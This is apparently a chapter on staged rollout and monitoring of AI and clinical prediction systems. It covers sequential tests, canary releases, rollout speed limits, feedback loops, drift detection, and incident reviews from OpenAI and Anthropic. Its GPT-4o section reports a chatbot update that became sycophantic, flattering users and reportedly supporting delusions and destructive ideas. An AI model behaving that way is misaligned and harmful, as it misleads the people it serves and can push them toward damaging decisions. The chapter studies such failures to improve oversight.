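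When some patients are much sicker than others, the scores have to account for each patient's risk. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a version of Wald's test to deaths within 30 days of heart-bypass surgery, using 23,020 admissions to Massachusetts hospitals between 2002 and 2007. The aim was to find hospitals where the odds of death were at least double what the patients' conditions predicted. In the standard form of such a test, the death of a patient with expected risk p adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the total, and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). A death therefore adds 0.68 if the patient's risk was 1% but only 0.43 if it was 30%. The study's test flagged six cases of unusually high yearly mortality at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had found five cases at two hospitals.

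Risk adjustment cannot correct for a hidden confounder such as unrecorded severity, and more data will only make a wrong conclusion more certain. For this reason, *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines a sequential test with a separate correction for bias.

### Guardrail metrics and canary tests

Operators usually worry that a system meant to improve one or two things will damage many others. A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not worsen by more than a set amount if the rollout is to continue. For the sepsis alert, one guardrail metric might be the average time nurses take to answer other patients' calls, which must not rise by more than a minute.

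Uber has published its rule for releasing new software. For each metric, it sets a threshold and compares users with and without the change. It calculates a confidence interval for the difference that remains valid however often anyone checks it, and reports a regression if the difference exceeds the threshold. If the test reaches its planned sample size without finding a regression, Uber treats the rollout as safe on that metric.

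That rule makes the sample size very important, because a small test often misses a real effect. Suppose the nurses' response time has risen by 0.4 minutes, with an interval from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.1. The hospital has neither shown nor ruled out a rise of more than a minute. A more cautious hospital would withdraw the alert if the whole interval lay above one minute, expand it if the whole interval lay below, and otherwise hold and collect more data.

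Netflix applies sequential tests to what engineers call a *canary test*, after the birds that miners once carried to warn them of gas. Lindon of Netflix, writing in *ERCIM News* in 2026, describes the method:

1. A small random group of devices receives the new software, and a comparison group keeps the old version.
2. Both groups send back measurements such as how long the app takes to load and how often a video pauses to reload.
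3. Sequential tests compare the groups in real time, and the company aborts the release if performance has got worse.

Lindon argues that group sequential designs suit this work badly because they allow only a few planned looks at the data, and every minute of delay leaves more people with faulty software. He also mentions a newer way to measure AI systems, in which one language model scores the quality of another's output.

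A single canary test may track hundreds of metrics. If 200 unaffected metrics are each tested at the 5% level, about ten will raise false alarms. Lindon recommends methods that use *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. The likelihood ratio behind Wald's test is one example. For a single metric, raising an alarm at an e-value of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. With 200 metrics, the procedure he cites, e-BH, requires an e-value of 4,000 to raise an alarm for one metric alone, or 400 each to raise alarms for ten. On average, at most 5% of its alarms are then false, however the metrics depend on one another.

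This protection makes each metric less sensitive. In the example of 1% against 2%, every failure doubles the likelihood ratio, so five early failures raise it above 20, but reaching 4,000 takes at least twelve. An operator that tracks patient deaths alongside 199 measures of software speed would do better to set a separate limit for deaths.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

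The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. They included new uses of the model's memory of past conversations, fresher data and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI used the ratings in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

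The model then went through the usual checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored test questions on mathematics, coding, personality and other matters | Generally good |
| A/B test, a randomised comparison with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

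OpenAI launched the new version because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few testers. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear from user feedback and internal signals that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives, as a quick, partial remedy. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

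A better sequential test would not have prevented the launch. The A/B test relied on users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. People may well reward a model that flatters them, so flattery could raise the measures OpenAI was watching. With more users in the test, OpenAI would have become more certain that people liked the model, and Wald's method would have reached the limit for expansion sooner. Using thumbs ratings in training made the problem worse, because the test then partly measured how well the model had learned to earn good ratings.

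OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but without a metric this written goal could not stop the rollout. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had an entire section on sycophancy, and that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the intended ones. OpenAI's researchers had also been studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

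OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also proposed an early-testing phase for volunteers, and promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

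The new tests cover a harm that OpenAI now knows about. By keeping its commitment to heed testers' impressions, OpenAI could also catch harms nobody has identified yet. That commitment is harder to apply, because experts may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and a company that halted every such update would release very little. OpenAI could learn how much weight these doubts deserve by recording them before every launch and checking later which were justified.

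### Growing faster than the evidence

OpenAI expanded its GPT‑4o update from a small test to all ChatGPT users in about two days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A stage limited to 1% of them would still have reached about 5 million people, but it would have spared the other 495 million while staff looked into the complaints. Such a stage should last longer when the harm takes longer to become visible.

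Suppose the operator multiplies exposure by g at every stage, each stage lasts a time s, and harm appears after a delay L. By the time the first harm is visible, exposure has grown by a factor of

g^(L/s).

If a hospital group doubles the number of patients every month and harm takes three months to appear, the number of patients will have grown by a factor of 2³, or 8, by then. If an online service grows tenfold each week and harm takes four weeks to appear, the factor is 10⁴, or 10,000. A service that began with 1,000 users would have 10 million by the time any harm to the first users appeared.

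The factor also roughly equals the number of people the system will have harmed by the time anyone notices the first. If one patient in 10,000 is harmed, the first case will typically be among the first 10,000 or so patients. The total number of patients then grows by this factor during the delay, so on average about 8 people will have been harmed under monthly doubling and about 10,000 under weekly tenfold growth, and most of them will not show it yet.

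A stage has to last at least as long as the delay to keep the factor down to a single step of growth. The delay includes the time it takes for the harm to develop, for someone to record the case, for enough cases to accumulate for a test to reach its limit, and for the operator to act. In Pocock's lymphoma example, doctors needed up to several weeks to see whether a tumour had shrunk, so he suggested allowing three months for each patient. That pushed the first analysis back from January to April 1973, while more patients joined the trial.

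Delay also weakens the forecasts described earlier, which depend on the size of the next stage compared with the exposure so far. Suppose the hospital group treats 100, 200, 400 and 800 patients in four successive months and plans to treat 1,600 in the fifth, about as many as the 1,500 already treated. If harm appeared immediately, a clean record and a 90% prior probability of no fault would guarantee at least a 97% chance of a clean fifth month. But if harm takes three months to appear, the group knows the outcome only for the first 100 patients. The next stage is then 16 times the known exposure, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 92%.

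Cloud companies deal with the same problem by building a pause, which engineers call *bake time*, into each step. Microsoft describes using a system called Gandalf to monitor software rollouts across its cloud service and decide whether each should continue. Gandalf runs a fast analysis of faults in the hour before and after each installation, and a slower one that usually covers 30 days. The slower analysis is needed because some faults take several days to appear, and others affect each group of machines too slightly for anyone monitoring a single group to notice. When several rollouts overlap, Gandalf gives more weight to recent ones as the likely cause of a new fault. This works well for most software errors, but it would make harm that appears after a long delay harder to trace to the right update.

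### A speed limit for a new technology

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how a regulator should control the pace of a rollout when a company would rather go faster. It distinguishes learning *by doing*, when wider use reveals a technology's effects, from learning *by waiting*, when time alone reveals them. Learning by doing risks spreading a harmful technology that nobody can withdraw, while learning by waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

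An operator who has run a system widely for a week and on one ward for a year may still not know what a year of wide use would do, because some side effects appear only when a system is used both widely and for a long time.

A small example shows the trade-off. Ten hospitals could use an alert for two years. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, in which case each hospital using it gains 1 unit of benefit a year. Otherwise each loses 3 units a year, and once a hospital adopts the alert, the effects continue. A year of use in one hospital would reveal which is true. The expected benefits to society are:

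| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hospitals at once | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One hospital first, then the rest if the alert is safe | 0.2 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| No hospitals in year 1, if outside research gives the answer | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All ten at once, if withdrawal ended all the harm | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Starting everywhere has a positive expected value, but starting with one hospital is worth nearly twice as much. If the developer shares fully in the gains but bears only a third of the losses, starting everywhere is worth 12 to the developer and starting with one hospital only 8.4, so it will start everywhere unless someone prevents it.

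As a remedy, Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the technology may have spread at each date. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as it learns. In the example, the cap would be one hospital in the first year, rising to ten if the alert proved safe.

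They prove that this policy gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company will learn or how strongly it favours speed. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, no policy can do better than direct control by the regulator, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that. The harder part is to show that a better-informed company never brings the result below that level. If a company that is more willing to take risks than society goes slower than the cap, it must have good reason to, and society gains from its caution.

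A tax on expansion offers no such guarantee. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) showed this in a simpler model. If the main danger is a rare disaster, every month without one makes the company slightly more optimistic. It may stay optimistic enough to keep paying the tax and expanding, even after a regulator with the same information would have stopped the expansion. In the worst case the losses are unlimited, which a firm cap would prevent.

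A regulator may announce a policy and later prefer to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that the regulator will always have reason to keep.

These conclusions depend on some strong assumptions:

- The technology is either beneficial or harmful as a whole. A sepsis alert may help on surgical wards and do harm on children's wards.
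- Its spread can never be reversed. The last row of the table shows how much this matters, since full and immediate withdrawal would make starting everywhere the best plan.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator. In medicine, a regulator may hold reports of harm from hundreds of hospitals that the developer has never seen.
- There is a single company, so the model leaves out the pressure to keep up with rivals.

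Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how to monitor and enforce them. They do show how a regulator calculating the cap can include another benefit of going slowly, which is that people have time to make the technology safer. The cap keeps its guarantees when this benefit is included.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying a rollout out of caution also harms people when the system works. Kaiser Permanente introduced its alert in stages, and the last hospital got it two and a half years after the first. If the alert saved as many lives as researchers estimated, patients at that last hospital went without a life-saving system during that time. The staggered start also provided much of the evidence that the alert worked, so some of the delay was needed to find that out.

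In the ten-hospital example, holding nine hospitals back for a year gives up 9 × 0.2, or 1.8 units of expected benefit. In the second year it avoids 9 × 0.2 × 3, or 5.4 units of expected loss, so waiting is worthwhile. If the chance that the alert is harmful were below one in seven, starting everywhere would be better for society. But if the harm would last ten more years instead of one, waiting would be worthwhile even at a chance of one in 30. The case for delay therefore depends on how long a harm would last as well as how likely it is.

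Some evidence comes only from use. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its tests would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtler problems. Similarly, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, partly because continued scaling had taught people a great deal about both the benefits and the dangers.

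Very small stages can leave a rare harm undiscovered for years. Under the rule of three, bounding the rate of a harm at 0.1% requires 3,000 cases without the harm. Collecting them takes 30 months at 100 patients a month, but only three at 1,000 a month. But if an injury takes 90 days to appear, treating ten times as many patients will not reveal it much sooner and will expose ten times as many people. An operator worried mainly about rare, immediate failures therefore has a reason to expand steadily, while one worried about delayed harm should hold the system at its present size and follow the existing patients.

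Stopping rules can also reduce the harm caused by waiting. Pocock notes that doctors generally considered it unethical to wait for every patient's result before drawing conclusions about a cancer treatment, because some patients would keep receiving the worse treatment in the meantime. With a sequential test, the operator can expand a good system as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which on average is well before a fixed-length trial would end.

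### What rollback cannot undo

A *rollback* returns the operator to the previous version or procedure. It ends new exposure, but harm already under way continues. Suppose the alert at the hospital group that doubled its patients each month causes an injury in 1% of patients, and the injury appears after three months. By the end of the fourth month, the group has treated 1,500 patients and has probably found the first injury. If it switches the alert off that day, it can still expect about 14 more injuries over the next three months. The hospitals therefore need a list of everyone the system affected, so that doctors can examine and perhaps treat them before the injury appears.

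Withdrawal can also require care. Pocock notes that when a drug trial stops early, doctors can either take patients off the worse treatment at once or let them complete the course. A hospital that removes its alert may have reassigned the nurses who used to make regular checks, so switching off the software will not restore those checks. The hospital should keep the regular checks staffed and in practice until it is sure it will not need them.

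People also keep what they have learned or come to believe after a system is withdrawn. At Penda Health, clinicians with the AI tool began to avoid the mistakes it had flagged, and some of that improvement would probably have lasted after a rollback. The effects of bad advice can also last. Before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, users widely reported that ChatGPT had supported outright delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Tuesday the company could restore the old model for everyone, but if a user had left a job or stopped taking medicine over the weekend with the model's encouragement, restoring the old model would not reverse that.

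## Monitoring when the AI changes the outcomes it predicts

A hospital that has rolled out its sepsis alert everywhere still has to check it, because patients, equipment and treatments keep changing. In the silent trial, the hospital checked the alert by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. Now staff respond to the alerts and their responses change what happens, so the same comparison can make a useful alert look worthless or a harmful model look accurate.

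### Correct alerts that look false

Suppose the alert flags 100 of 200 patients. If nobody responded, 40 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 10 of the others. Once the alert is in use, staff treat flagged patients early and prevent half of the 40 cases. The records do not show whom the treatment saved, so 20 correct alerts look like false alarms:

| | Silent trial | Alert in use |
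|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Alerts that look correct | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Because the alert has only two levels, its AUROC, the ranking measure from earlier sections, is the average of the share of deteriorating patients it flagged and the share of stable patients it did not flag. In the silent trial, these shares were 40 of 50 and 90 of 150. With the alert in use, they are 20 of 30 and 90 of 170.

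If staff responded so well that only 10 flagged patients deteriorated, the AUROC would be 0.50, the same as guessing. A manager who switched the alert off because of that score would cause 30 more patients to deteriorate.

Retraining the model on the new records can also undo the benefit. The new model would estimate a 20% risk for the kind of patients the old model flagged. If the alert threshold were 30%, the new model would not flag them, staff would stop responding, and the number who deteriorate would return to 40.

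Other distortions make the model look better than it is. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes *verification bias*, in which a test result affects whether the patient gets a definitive examination. Suppose 40 patients have an infection and the alert flags 20 of them. Doctors order blood cultures for all 20 flagged patients but for only 10 of the others. Even if every culture is accurate, the hospital finds only 30 infections, 20 of them flagged, and concludes that the alert catches 67% of cases when it catches 50%. If the hospital defines sepsis by orders for cultures and antibiotics, an alert can also help make its own prediction appear correct by prompting those orders.

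### A harmful model whose score improves

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer unnecessary radiotherapy, which has side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. The centre then reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help.

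To put numbers on this, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. The centre used to treat everyone:

| | Treat everyone | Treat only slow tumours | Treat only fast tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 | 20 | 40 |
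| Overall survival | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

When the centre treated everyone, 60% of survivors had slow tumours and 60% of those who died had fast ones, so the AUROC, which here is the average of the two percentages, was 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of 80 survivors (75%) had slow tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died (67%) had fast ones, which raises the AUROC to 0.71. The model now separates survivors from deaths better because withholding treatment widened the gap in survival between patients with slow and fast tumours.

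The last column shows the policy the centre should have chosen. It spares 100 patients the side effects and causes no extra deaths, but the AUROC stays at 0.60. A centre that chose between the policies by AUROC would pick the one under which 20 more people die.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that this happens whenever treatment harms nobody's chances and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook. The proof makes no use of the model's accuracy on past records, so a high score there offers no protection. They also work out what a change in AUROC means in each situation:

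| New policy | Who got treatment before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a poor outlook | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a poor outlook | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The sepsis alert belongs in the first row and the radiotherapy model in the last. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even when they considered only treatments that help on average. They do not show that any model in use has caused this kind of harm. But they point out that doctors use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, which is the kind of policy that could cause it.

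### What steady calibration means

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match what happens, so that 40% of patients given a 40% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment did not affect the outcome. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

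A calibration check would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But the sepsis alert also becomes miscalibrated when it works. It predicts that 40% of flagged patients will deteriorate, and only 20% do. The hospital cannot tell from these figures whether the alert is saving people or this year's patients are healthier in some unrecorded way.

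The conclusion about usefulness is too strong if patients care about anything besides the predicted outcome. If the centre treated only fast tumours, the model would stay perfectly calibrated, at 60% and 40%, yet using it would spare half the patients the side effects of radiotherapy.

Both results assume that the model divides patients by a single yes-or-no characteristic, that doctors previously treated everyone or nobody, that they now follow the model's threshold exactly, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet these conditions. Doctors gave some sepsis patients early antibiotics before any alert existed, and they ignore some alerts now. A broken data feed can also lower the AUROC. The table is therefore a good reason not to treat a rising score as success, but a hospital could not use it alone to decide whether to keep an alert. To make that decision, van Amsterdam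 and colleagues recommend randomising which clinicians have access to the model, as Penda Health did.

### Adjusting for the treatment given

A hospital that cannot keep running such trials needs another way to tell whether the model is failing or doctors are preventing the outcomes it predicts. One method adjusts the records for the treatment each patient received. Feng and colleagues examine this method for a model that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days.

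Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 40% would return if nobody followed up. Half of the patients are frail, and doctors book follow-up for most of them:

| | Frail | Not frail |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without follow-up | 50 | 200 |
| Of these, readmitted | 25 (50%) | 60 (30%) |
| Patients with follow-up | 450 | 300 |
| Of these, readmitted | 135 (30%) | 60 (20%) |

In all, 280 patients return, so only 28% of the alerts appear correct in the raw records. Among the 250 patients without follow-up the figure is 34%, which is still too low because doctors mostly chose healthier patients to go without it. The weighting used earlier for off-policy evaluation corrects this. Each frail patient without follow-up represents 10 frail patients, and each other patient without follow-up represents 2.5 such patients. Of those without follow-up, 25 frail patients and 60 others return, so the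 weighted count is 25 × 10 + 60 × 2.5, or 400 readmissions among 1,000 patients, which is the correct 40%.

Weighting doesn't withhold treatment from anyone, but it still requires a record of everything that influenced the doctors' choices and some untreated patients of every kind. Feng and colleagues note that a more accurate model makes it more likely that doctors will treat every patient of some kinds. The hospital also has to spend a period after launch learning which patients doctors treat before it can start monitoring, and then watch for changes in that pattern.

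If the hospital randomly assigns follow-up, it knows every patient's probability of treatment, which removes the risk of a hidden confounder. The ethical problem is that some patients miss an appointment their doctor would have booked. The hospital can reduce this problem by weighting the odds towards the recommended choice.

Feng and colleagues compared the methods in 12 simulated situations. In each, the risk of readmission rose suddenly after 500 patients, either for everyone or for a subgroup. Monitoring the raw records detected the change fastest when everyone's risk rose, partly because the share of correct alerts had already dropped when the model went into use. In some other situations, it was among the slowest methods. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the risk rose for patients with follow-up, which doctors gave less often, but slowed it when the risk rose for patients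 without follow-up.

The fastest method that accounted for treatment used no weights. The model predicts two risks for each patient, one with follow-up and one without. The hospital compares the outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received, then adds up the differences within chosen subgroups to find any in which the model is overconfident. The method worked about as well on ordinary records as on randomised ones, although on ordinary records it still assumes that no hidden confounder influenced treatment. An alarm is also harder to interpret, because the model may have been slightly wrong about a small subgroup from the start.

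### Watching only untreated patients

A simpler remedy is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment, because the alert cannot have changed their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, work out when this is valid. An AUROC for untreated patients alone would be misleading, since most of them are at low risk. The hospital should instead check calibration by comparing the predicted risk with the observed outcome rate among untreated patients who had the same prediction.

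The method is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics would have fared equally well without treatment. The second, weaker condition allows the two groups to differ as long as the resulting error stays constant. In the readmission example, the figure for untreated patients was 34% when the true one was 40%. If every patient's risk rises by 10 points and doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way, the untreated figure rises to 44%, which is still 6 points too low but shows the full increase.

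The increase looks smaller if the doctors change their habits at the same time. If they began to follow up 490 of the 500 frail patients instead of 450, the untreated figure would rise only to 41%. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, the power to detect a change in risk fell by 30% when doctors' habits changed at the same time. They consider such a coincidence unlikely, but their example of why habits might change is a doctor who suspects that the model has got worse and starts relying more on other signs. That doctor would change habits soon after the model began to fail.

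Too much trust in the model also makes faults slower to detect. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, hardly any high-risk patients remain to monitor, and a fault that mainly affects such patients can go unnoticed for much longer. In the simulations, trust made little difference when risks shifted at both ends of the scale.

Feng and colleagues also tested the method on real records, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was left unchanged, but a continually retrained version remained calibrated. Retraining makes alarms less frequent or delays them because it can repair a fault before the monitoring detects it. In their simulations, they retrained the models only on untreated patients so that the models did not learn to predict low risk for patients whom treatment had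 protected.

### Withholding a random share of alerts

The most direct remedy is to hide some alerts at random and track those patients' outcomes. Feng and colleagues mention earlier research that suggested doing this where it is ethical. Suppose the sepsis alert flags 200 patients a month, of whom 40% would deteriorate without the alert and 20% do with it, and the hospital hides one alert in ten. The outcomes of patients with hidden alerts show how accurate the alert still is, and comparing them with the outcomes of the other flagged patients shows how much the response helps. The hospital can measure both without knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others.

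The drawback is that detection is slow. The hospital needs about 180 hidden alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true share of correct alerts from 40% to 30%, using a single test at the 5% level. At 20 hidden alerts a month, that takes nine months. Hiding half the alerts would cut this to less than two months, but while the alert still works, it would also cause 20 additional patients a month to deteriorate, compared with 4 when 10% are hidden. The visible alerts provide far more data, but a fall from 20% to 15% in the share followed by deterioration could mean either that the model has become less accurate or that staff are preventing more of the deteriorations it predicts.

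A hospital that already has strong evidence of benefit will find it hard to defend hiding even 10% of alerts. It could hide alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would then learn nothing about the model's accuracy for the sickest patients. Staff may also apply what they learn from visible alerts to patients whose alerts are hidden, as at Penda Health.

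| Remedy | What the hospital must know | Ethical cost | Speed of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by treatment given | Everything that influenced doctors' choices | No patient loses treatment | Slow where doctors rarely make one of the choices |
| Monitoring untreated patients | That doctors choose whom to treat in a stable way, or use only recorded information | No patient loses treatment | Slow where doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk |
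| Randomising treatment | The probability of treatment, which the hospital sets | Some patients miss treatment a doctor would have given | Faster for rarely given treatments, slower for common ones |
| Hiding random alerts | Which alerts it hid | Some patients lose a useful warning | Depends on the share hidden |

### Monitoring without outcomes

All these methods need outcomes, which may take months to arrive. *Drift detection* is quicker because it uses only the model's inputs or scores. A program compares recent values with those from a reference period and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. In the Toronto kidney trial, counting the flags would have shown that something was wrong, since the model flagged every scan.

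Suppose that a ward normally has 10 infected patients in every 100. Fever occurs in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90, so 26% of patients have a fever. One month the share rises to 38%. With 1,000 patients, chance alone would rarely move it by more than 3 points, so something has changed. What that implies for an alert triggered by fever depends on the cause:

| What changed | Infected patients per 100 | Alerts that are correct |
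|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal month) | 10 | 31% |
| More patients have a fever, and the risk for a patient with a fever is the same as before | 13 | 31% |
| More patients are infected, and infection causes fever as often as before | 30 | 63% |
| New thermometers read too high | 10 | 21% to 26% |

The temperature readings fit all three explanations equally well, so the alert may be as accurate as before, twice as accurate or less accurate. Drift detection also misses changes that don't affect the inputs. For example, a new strain of bacteria could make the same fever more dangerous without changing the share of patients who have a fever.

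Some tools estimate a model's accuracy without new outcome data. One method assumes the model's predicted probabilities are accurate. If 100 flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 40%, the method estimates that about 40 of the alerts are correct. Another method reweights old cases to match the new mix of patients. For example, if a model was right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 30% to 60%, the estimated accuracy falls from 84% to 78%.

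Both methods assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics still face the same risk, as in the second row of the table. Inputs and scores alone cannot show whether this is true. Two hospitals could record identical inputs and scores every day while 40% of flagged patients deteriorated in one and 10% in the other. Any method that uses only those data would give both hospitals the same answer, which would be wrong for at least one.

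An alert that works makes the assumption false, because patients with the same signs now get earlier treatment. The first method would still estimate that 40% of alerts are correct when 20% of flagged patients deteriorate. That may be the share who would have deteriorated without a response, but the method would also give 40% if the response had never helped anyone. Drift alarms and these estimates are useful for deciding when and where to run the next random audit, which does measure outcomes.

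### Three faults at Anthropic

Companies that run AI chatbots rarely learn whether an answer was right. They rely instead on *evaluations*, sets of test tasks with known answers, and on complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how its evaluations missed a decline in the quality of its Claude models that users had noticed. Three faults overlapped:

| Fault | Began | Effect |
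|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers configured for very long inputs | August 5 | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| New code for choosing each word exposed an older software bug | August 25–26 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

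Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Staff didn't immediately connect the increase to that change. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and finished correcting the first fault across all the services that offer its models on September 18.

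Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

A fault like this barely changes the average. Suppose that a working server gives a good answer 80% of the time and a faulty one 40%. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, the overall rate falls by only about a third of a percentage point. Detecting that would take roughly 250,000 graded answers from before the fault began and as many from after. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take about 20 answers from each, but only someone who already suspected the servers would think to do it. The fault was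 easier for individual users to notice, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so an unlucky user got one bad answer after another. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, but it missed another decline the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes to the product. One lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour's inactivity, but kept deleting it at every later step, which made Claude seem forgetful. The third told the model to write shorter answers.

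At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the deletion fault harder to reproduce. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, but one of a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic plans to have more staff use exactly the version that customers have, and to gradually release any change that might reduce the model's abilities. Anthropic wrote both accounts, and in both it credits users' reports with helping to find the faults. A company that depends on such reports should make them easy to submit, and should record the software version and server behind each one so that staff can look for patterns among complaints that seem unrelated.

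### What NIST found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems in use. It held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and examined 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the resulting report, finds that people across the industry agree that monitoring is needed but have few validated methods and no common vocabulary yet. Practitioners said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do when a measurement looked wrong.

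Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. The unsolved problems they list include detecting drift and capturing feedback loops between people and AI. Human interaction took up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Their report collects opinions and published claims but does not test any monitoring method. It concentrates on generative AI, though they consider the ideas relevant to other kinds.

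Several of the report's findings match Anthropic's experience. Participants worried that monitoring would intrude on users' privacy, and that people could not review outputs fast enough as use of a system grew. The report also describes how information is divided between organisations. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they tell it, and customers often cannot see how the model works or what data it was trained on. For a sepsis alert, the supplier may hold the stored scores while the hospital holds the records of treatments and outcomes. Adjusting for treatment requires the scores, treatments and outcomes together, so a hospital that buys an alert should make sure its contract gives it every score, including those too low to trigger a message.

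## Limits and fallbacks that work without full knowledge

Monitoring finds a fault after the fault has begun to cause harm, which is too late if a controller can burst a pipe within seconds. Engineers therefore put limits between an AI system and the equipment it controls. These limits must work even when nobody can explain the AI system's decisions and part of the plant's state is hidden.

### Propose, check, fall back

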